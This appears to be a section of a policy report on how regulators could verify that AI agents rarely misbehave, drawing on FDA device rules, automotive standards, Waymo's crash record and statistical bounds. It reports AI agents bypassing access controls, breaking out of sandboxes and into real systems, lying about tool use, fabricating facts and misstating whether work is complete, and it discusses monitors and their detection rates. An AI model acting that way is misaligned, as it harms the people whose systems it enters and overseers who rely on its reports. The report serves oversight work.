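The FDA expects test data to be independent of training data. Its 2021 principles for good machine learning practice, published with the Canadian and British regulators, list patients, equipment and sites as possible sources of dependence. For example, if scans from one hospital appear in both sets, a model may score well on the test because it has learned the quirks of that hospital's scanner.

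Collecting new scans for every version of the software is expensive, so the FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images allows manufacturers to reuse test data under certain controls. Manufacturers should draw cases at random from a growing collection, limit how often they use each case, retire cases that no longer represent current practice, and log every access to the data. A firewall should keep the cases away from the algorithm's developers, who may see only summary results.

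An AI regulator could adopt these controls almost unchanged. They are weaker than giving a test set to an independent custodian, because the manufacturer runs the firewall itself, but the regulator can inspect the log.

Updates pose a further problem because approval covers only the version that the FDA reviewed. A manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which specifies what it intends to change, how it will test each change, and what result the new version must achieve. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain its software on scans from a new machine if sensitivity stays above a stated level, but it would not let the manufacturer turn an eye test into a skin test. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled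 Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce text, images and other content. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in it.

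Manufacturers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The paper says that for generative AI, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) had already given the example of a diagnostic chatbot that could receive a combination of laboratory results, vital signs and free text that never came up during development. The same input can also produce different outputs.

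It isn't entirely clear whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports that the FDA cleared a language model product from the company UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. For that reason, officials may not count it as generative AI.

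**The risk grid.** The paper would place each software function on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, from giving neutral information, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. Innolitics gives several of the paper's examples:

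| What the software does | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice does not lower its risk ranking. Software for patients may rank as riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also consider how a long conversation might drift from giving information to giving instructions.

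*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971. One axis, how independently the software acts, corresponds to the probability that an error causes harm, because fewer people check software that acts more independently. The other axis corresponds to severity. But neither measures how often the software is wrong. Like IEC 62304, the grid takes a failure as given and is used to assess what would follow.

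Medical schools can't test doctors on every patient they might meet, so they rely on examinations and supervised practice. The FDA is considering a similar competency assessment for generative AI. A device would first be tested in laboratory benchmarks on ten elements, including clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies, staying within its role when users try to manipulate it, and consistency across repeated runs. For agents, the benchmarks would also test whether the device detects errors in its tools and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

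The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could test the device on past patients' data, run it silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's answers in real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The graders, including any that are language models, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

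The paper doesn't say how large these tests should be, and Lenz expects sample size to be one of the main difficulties. Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, had warned an advisory meeting that benchmarks risk overfitting and that expert review is costly and subjective, according to the FDA's summary.

The FDA suggests monitoring devices after sale by repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, which would reduce its clients' costs before launch. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

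Lenz points out that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in April 2026 the agency refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, partly because of the limits of monitoring. Sampling also finds rare failures slowly. Clinicians who reviewed 1,000 random outputs a month would need about 25 years to review 299,572 outputs.

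Many device manufacturers will build on another company's model and may know little about how it works. The FDA proposes voluntary master files, in which the model's developer would confidentially describe its design, training data, known failures in healthcare, safeguards, and how updates will be announced. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. A file would not count as approval of the model for any use, and each manufacturer would still have to evaluate its own finished device. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

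### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants objective criteria and worked examples because two manufacturers might otherwise place similar devices differently. It also worries that sharp boundaries could lead companies to design around a category instead of reducing the risk.

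The Chamber also objects to "competency". It would prefer that manufacturers test the specific tasks in the intended use and report where the device is reliable and where it isn't, without implying general, human-like competence. This is closer to the evidence needed to claim that a failure is rare, since a high examination score doesn't specify which failure is rare or under what conditions.

Healthcare providers were more concerned with who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the companies that make these tools to answer for their safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. MedTech Dive reports that a hospital representative made a similar case about monitoring, saying that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may not have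 the staff to monitor AI themselves.

After the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its review routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### What carries over to general-purpose models

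The FDA can work with general-purpose models because it evaluates the finished device, not the model inside it. The same model might help identify tumours in one product and explain laboratory reports in another, and each product has its own intended use. Other regulators could likewise evaluate particular deployments. If a hospital uses an agent for billing, it can list the systems and logins the agent needs, and testers can sample billing sessions and assess the damage an unlisted login could cause.

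The example claim covers everything customers do with the model, so a regulator has no single purpose whose benefits it can weigh against the failures. Testing each deployment separately would let the regulator weigh each use on its own, but it would take far more testing. If 1,000 businesses each had to support the claim for their own use, they would need about 300 million sessions without a failure in total. They could pool their results only for a claim about their combined use, and the average could hide one business's high failure rate.

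Unbounded inputs are a harder problem. IDx-DR accepts only photographs of the retina and rejects those it can't read, which in the trial was about 4% of patients' images. Customers pay for a general-purpose agent because it accepts almost anything. Testing a model's competence, as examiners test doctors, is a reasonable response, but the comparison is weak for rare misbehaviour. Examiners have long experience of how people behave after passing medical examinations. They have much less experience with models, which can do well on hard questions and fail on easy ones. A model's fault is also present in every copy, so it can affect many more people than one doctor's bad habit.

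Change plans could partly carry over to AI models. A developer could agree in advance that any update must pass the same test on fresh sessions before release. With monthly updates, the example claim would require about 3.6 million clean sessions a year. The plans work for devices because manufacturers can describe the changes they intend to make. A developer training a new model often can't predict how its behaviour will change, so the model would need a new review, not just a repeat of the old tests. A business that builds on someone else's model also needs a contract that fixes the version or at least requires notice of updates.

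The most useful practice to copy is to assume failure and control the consequences. Suppose an agent comes across a stray password in 1 in 100 sessions, and the regulator assumes that the agent always tries to use it. If an access-control program stops all but 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, unauthorised logins succeed in 1 in 100,000 sessions. Showing that the program is that reliable takes 2,995 attempts, all of them blocked, which is about a hundredth of the number of sessions needed to test the agent. This would support a narrower claim than the example claim, which also counts blocked attempts.

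The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't affect how well the control works. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for a pump, because faulty software doesn't try to bypass the valve. An agent might try to bypass its control, since current models can find and exploit flaws in other programs, and some have done so during tests. The 2,995 attempts would therefore have to include sessions in which a capable agent, or a red team using one, deliberately tries to get past the access control.

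## How automotive software is validated, and where the method stops

Carmakers, like makers of medical devices, mostly manage software faults without estimating how often they will occur. But developers of self-driving cars can also count failures over hundreds of millions of miles, so self-driving cars are the best existing test of whether counting can support a claim that failures are rare.

### Integrity levels

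ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to kill). Exposure runs from E1 (situations drivers hardly ever meet) to E4 (situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time). Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

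Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. A hazard with the worst rating on all three scales is ASIL D, and each one-step improvement on any scale lowers the level by one. For example, a steering fault that could make a car swerve into oncoming traffic is ASIL D because it could kill people, cars spend much of their time on roads where it could happen, and few drivers could correct it. If it could happen only in conditions that make up 1% to 10% of driving time, it would be ASIL C. In a car without a driver, nobody can correct the fault, so controllability usually gets the worst rating.

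The standard does set numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out. For ASIL D, dangerous failures of this kind should occur less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts and the share of faults that the car's self-checks catch.

Software doesn't wear out, so the standard lists development methods for each level, such as design reviews and automated code analysis, instead of applying the targets. For ASIL D, it strongly recommends tests showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. "ASIL D software" therefore means software developed with the strictest methods, and nobody has shown that it fails less than once in 100 million hours. Showing that by testing would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for one car.

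### Harm without a fault

A self-driving car can also cause a crash when nothing has broken. For example, a camera system might mistake a white lorry for bright sky, even though the camera and code work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they find, and search for unknown ones in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. They also set a target for this testing, such as a number of kilometres without a certain kind of dangerous event, but the standard doesn't specify the number.

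The misbehaviour in the example claim is closer to this kind of failure than to a malfunction, because every computer involved may be working correctly when an agent uses a stray password.

A third standard, UL 4600, requires developers of autonomous products to write a safety case. It lists the topics the case must address but doesn't set a pass mark for the vehicle's performance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for a British defence research agency, count UL 4600 among approaches that set broad objectives and let developers choose how to show they have met them. This flexibility suits new technology, but how convincing a case is depends on the quality of its argument and its reviewers.

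### The rules in late 2026

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its forum on vehicle rules adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must support this with a safety case, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also have an audited safety management system, report critical events promptly, and submit safety data every year. The rules assume that the software doesn't change its own driving behaviour while on the road.

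The rules set no maximum crash rate. Japan's representative said at a UN session in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation.

The UN rules for self-driving cars come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in places where a regulator must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers countries including the United States, Canada and China, but has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), although Sandhu and colleagues expected the non-binding version to enter into force sooner. China is preparing mandatory standards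 based on the non-binding version, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

California updated its own rules in April 2026. A developer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Driving 50,000 miles provides almost no statistical evidence about deaths, because even if nobody died, the upper bound on the cars' death rate would be about 5,500 times the rate for American drivers. The requirement makes more sense as a way to find common problems before the cars drive without safety drivers.

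### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, then by the formula for clean tests, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

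Showing an improvement takes much longer. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate, the approximate distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The required distance grows very quickly as λ gets closer to H. Showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

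| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

Measuring the injury rate takes fewer miles than measuring the death rate because injuries are about 70 times as common. A regulator can therefore learn about injuries years earlier, but can't assume that deaths will fall by the same proportion. A self-driving car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

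The formula is unreliable for large improvements. For cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a record with no deaths must cover 275 million. The formula approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when there are few crashes. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. This is still far less than 11 billion, so verifying a large improvement takes fewer miles than verifying a small one.

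Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programmes, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles in American cities without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.75. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers.

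Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The Waymo cars' total was about 180 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, so chance could shift the reduction by only about three percentage points. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower, but that figure is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

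The comparison controls for several differences between Waymo's driving and human driving. It uses crash records from the counties where Waymo operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

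Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers and people in older cars. The age of the cars probably explains little, since a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo even when the comparison was with newer cars driven by people. But beating the average driver is easier than matching the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules.

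Outside researchers reached a broadly similar result with fewer miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but in Austin its crash rate was higher than theirs.

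The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles, it would have about seven injury crashes instead of three or four, but the rate for all miles would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million. Even if Waymo counted only the new release's miles, seven crashes would be weak evidence of a higher rate, since the old software would have at least that many over the same distance about 5% of the time.

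Waymo says it uses the pooled record to measure its overall effect on road safety, and decides whether each new release is ready through separate tests and a safety case. Waymo's current fleet of 4,488 cars could drive Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles in 11 to 12 years instead of about 500, but the software would still change many times before the cars finished.

### The freeway ban

Despite this record, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 that week, and another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

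Waymo's cars had already driven into freeway construction zones in May, and the company had taken corrective measures. A recall followed, which CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to cars that drove past signs closing the ramps. The documents for a second recall in November list eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars. Waymo has no permanent fix yet and is keeping its cars off freeways nationwide for now.

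None of these 11 incidents would have changed the 82% figure, because the comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes, and Waymo says the cars hit nothing and hurt nobody. The figure is still a fair measure of what it covers, but a car that drives into a construction site could kill the people working there. The DMV acted without waiting for a death, and it banned the cars only from the roads where the problem had occurred.

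Software fixes also need testing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether an earlier software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

### Where the method fails for general-purpose models

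A self-driving car has an operating domain, the set of roads and conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. Waymo's is partly defined by a map, and its filing with California's utilities regulator shows the area in northern California that the DMV approved in November 2025. A car can use its position to check whether it is inside that area. General-purpose models have no comparable boundary. An agent asked to tidy up some files can end up in a live database without crossing any boundary that software could detect.

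AI agents also have no natural unit like the mile. Odometers measure miles the same way whether a person or a machine is driving, and governments already estimate how far people drive. An agent session might last a minute or a day. If customers started giving an agent tasks ten times as long, its failure rate per session could rise several-fold even if the model had not changed.

There is also no agreed human baseline. Police forces record crashes, but nobody keeps national statistics on how often office workers use a login they weren't given. A large employer could measure this by auditing its access records. If 1,000 employees each did ten tasks a day for 230 days, and misused a login in 1 task in 100,000, the audit should find about 23 cases. But the result would depend heavily on that employer's habits, since sharing passwords is normal in some offices. A regulator would also still have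 to decide whether matching the human rate is good enough.

Road users seldom try to cause crashes, so miles of ordinary driving include most of the situations a car will encounter. But some users of AI models look for ways to make them misbehave, and share the methods that work. A failure rate measured in last month's sessions could be out of date as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak.

Shared faults affect both cars and AI models, but they could spread much faster among models. When three cars enter the same road closure, they aren't making independent mistakes as three human drivers would. Suppose a model misuses a certain kind of access token whenever it finds one, and it normally finds one in 1 session in 100,000. If an update to a popular programming tool left such tokens in 1 session in 100, unauthorised logins would become a thousand times as common, even though nobody had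 changed the model.

### What carries over

A list of permitted systems and logins, enforced by an access-control program, could serve as an agent's operating domain. After an incident, a regulator could restrict one permission, as the DMV restricted freeway driving, without withdrawing the whole product.

The three ratings in ISO 26262 also apply fairly well to AI agents. For an unauthorised login, severity depends on what the login gives access to, exposure on how often the agent comes across stray passwords, and controllability on whether someone can step in before any damage is done. Agents work quickly and often unattended, so controllability will usually be poor unless the developer adds a delay or an approval step. A regulator could use these ratings to decide which kinds of misbehaviour need the most evidence, but not to estimate how rare they are.

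A developer could collect that evidence in phases like California's. It could first release an agent that needs a person's approval to use any login, and count how often the agent asks to use one it wasn't given. The example claim is about attempts, so 299,572 of these sessions without such a request would support it, and any failures would do little harm. The agent might behave differently once nobody is approving its requests, so the developer would have to keep counting after that.

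Engineers also use importance sampling to study rare failures in physical systems. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes one method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The method learns where failures are likely, concentrates tests there, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate in normal operation. In one case, a simulated car had to avoid hitting the vehicle in front when that vehicle braked. The bound is valid only if the simulator is realistic and the engineers know how often each condition occurs in use. A few numbers, such as distance and speed, describe most of what matters in the braking test, but nobody has a similarly short description of the tasks that customers give an AI agent.

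Less serious events can give early warning of serious ones, as injuries do for deaths. For the example claim, a regulator could track how often an agent opens a file of passwords it doesn't need. But how often a warning sign is followed by a failure can change from one model to the next. In Anthropic's Siren test, the newer Claude models went on to unjustified use in at most about 8% of the scenarios in which they reached outside the sandbox, compared with at least 26% for the older Mythos 5. A regulator would therefore have to measure this rate again for each new model before treating fewer warning signs as evidence of fewer failures.

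## Records of failures in actual use

Tests can only imitate how customers use a model, but once the model is in use, the developer can study that use directly. At ten million agent sessions a day, customers run the 299,572 sessions required for the example claim in about 43 minutes. Real sessions also look less like tests. When OpenAI researchers had a model sort transcripts, it classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each set of ordinary evaluations.

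Failures are harder to notice in actual use than in tests. A tester who plants a password knows where to look for misuse, but an agent that uses a customer's login without permission during real work may leave no obvious trace.

### Estimating a failure rate from traffic

A developer can draw sessions at random from everything customers do, have a monitoring program flag the suspicious ones, and have people read those. As in a test, missed failures make the resulting rate too low. If the program and the readers together catch a share d of all failures, the corrected estimate is

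failure rate = confirmed failures / (d × sessions sampled)

An evaluator can measure d by seeding, which means secretly adding sessions with known failures and counting how many the monitor and readers catch.

Suppose the developer in the example claim samples two million sessions and confirms six unauthorised logins, or 0.3 per 100,000 sessions. The evaluator seeded another 200, of which the monitor and readers caught 120, so d is 60%. Dividing six by 0.6 gives a corrected estimate of ten failures, or 0.5 per 100,000, which is half the limit.

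However, the count of six failures could be low by chance. Allowing for that, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99 per 100,000, which barely supports the claim. But catching 120 out of 200 is also consistent with a detection rate of 54%, which would raise the bound to 1.1 per 100,000, too high to support the claim. A sample of three million sessions with nine confirmed failures would give a bound of 0.97 per 100,000 even at the lower detection rate.

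The seeded failures also have to resemble real ones. If half the real failures were of a kind that the monitor never detects, and the evaluator seeded none of that kind, the true rate would be twice the estimate. One check is to compare the monitor's findings with an independent record, such as the login history of the services the agent used.

Records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a car's safety monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that such logs can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

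### What developers have published

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reported on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took real conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the successor's behaviour. They then ran the same graders on the successor's real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories, including these:

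| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In "calculator hacking", a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real service closely enough. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, although they usually did better where a rate had changed by at least half. A regulator should therefore ask developers to follow up such forecasts with counts from actual use.

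All 20 rates for GPT-5.4 were above 1 in 100,000 replies. They are based on what a grading model flagged and are not corrected for what it missed.

Williams and colleagues also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They found no new kinds for GPT-5.4, and calculated that their sample of about 700,000 replies would probably have revealed any that occurred in more than 2.86 of every 100,000. The calculation assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, but they did not measure whether it does. If a kind had to appear 20 times before the search found it, the threshold would be about 4.8 in 100,000.

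The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. None came from business accounts or OpenAI's coding agent, and none had attached files, so they provide little evidence about unauthorised logins by agents.

A log can show no failures because logging was turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic system through which some 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters for dangerous biology requests did not run on this traffic. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off logging, so if an official had asked for the log in March 2026, it would have shown no flagged conversations.

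Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), people read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of red-team work and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. If the scan and the readers caught every serious case, the upper bound on the rate of such misuse is about 1 in 44 million exchanges. If they would have caught only one in a hundred, it is about 1 in 440,000. Adding known cases to the conversations and counting how many are caught would help a regulator choose between these figures.

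Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after its models broke into real systems, the company extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents. This monitoring could eventually show how often agents fail in real work, if the company also publishes how many sessions it checked and the monitoring's detection rate.

### Incidents without a denominator

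Incident reports are useful for finding kinds of failure that testers had not imagined, but they are poor evidence that a failure is rare. If a law only requires companies to report incidents, the regulator learns about the failures but not the number of sessions, so it cannot calculate a failure rate. The rate for Anthropic's four incidents, for instance, varied by a factor of more than 2,000 depending on which transcripts the company counted.

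A single incident can also make a true claim look false. If 100 customers each run 1,000 sessions of a model that makes unauthorised logins at exactly the highest rate the example claim allows, each customer has only a 1% chance of finding one, but there is a 63% chance that at least one customer will. The regulator may hear only from that customer, whose sessions taken alone would suggest that the claim is false.

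### The limits of a clean record

Heavy use can provide enough sessions for the example claim, but not for much rarer failures. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

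Butler and Finelli also considered a method in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer with no prior opinion of the software should believe. After the software has run for some time without failing, the observer should give it a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the software a 50% chance of running for a billion more.

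To show that an AI model fails in fewer than 1 in a billion sessions, a developer would need about three billion sessions without a failure. That would take 300 days at ten million sessions a day, and the developer might well replace the model sooner. Evidence from before release, such as tests and the design of safeguards, therefore has to support part of the claim.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

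Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with a record of use. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when failures are very rare, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less than a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars in three steps.

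1. **State a modest belief.** The assessor is, say, 90% confident that the cars' death rate is no higher than ε, a design goal 100 times better than human drivers. This confidence could come from checks on a simple backup system that stops the car safely.

2. **Find the least favourable prior.** Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that makes the final claim hardest to support. If no deaths occur, it puts the 90% at exactly ε, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, the limit to be shown, because a car that only just misses the limit is the hardest bad car to detect.

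3. **Update on the clean record.** If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p after n miles without a death is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

To show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet their design goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The ordinary test for a clean record requires 275 million miles.

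By the same formula, a regulator who is 90% confident that the model misuses logins in no more than 1 in a million sessions would need about 83,000 clean sessions to accept the example claim. One who is only 10% confident would need about 571,000, nearly twice the 299,572 in the ordinary test.

The method requires far more driving after a failure. For a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the 90% assessor needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior is one in which a good car almost never kills anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is bad. The method also never supports a limit stricter than ε, however long the record without failures.

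Much therefore depends on where the initial 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for learning from a method's past successes. If n comparable projects have all succeeded, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last eight claims of this kind had all held up in use could then start from 90%. But the rule applies only if the new project resembles the earlier ones. The engineers had no good measure of similarity for software, and regulators don't have one for AI models.

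### Strigini's argument

Regulators often act as if an approved claim were certainly true. In a June 2025 talk, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, argued that they should allow for claims that turn out to be wrong. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ of an accident on each flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to

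0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

That is 10,000 times the risk in the approved claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% of claims that are wrong, so proving an even lower rate for the airliners whose claims are correct would make no practical difference. The percentages are illustrative. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) suggests that companies and regulators study how often past claims were wrong, and by how much.

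The risk estimate falls as the airliner flies without failures, because a very dangerous one would probably have failed by now. Bishop and colleagues recalculate the worst case as the record grows, since a failure rate of 1 in 100 soon becomes implausible but a lower one may not. For example, an assessor who is 80% confident that the risk is at most 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 flights without failure to justify a risk estimate of 10⁻⁴.

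This estimate is an average over what the assessor believes, while the calculation for self-driving cars produces a limit at 95% confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) emphasises that the least favourable prior differs between the two. A regulator therefore has to choose which quantity to use before choosing the prior.

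### Letting use grow with the record

Airlines introduce a new type of aircraft gradually, which limits the harm if its safety claim is wrong. When they presented their paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) called it surprising that gradual introduction is not part of formal certification. A regulator could require it for AI models by tying the number of permitted sessions to the number completed so far without misbehavior.

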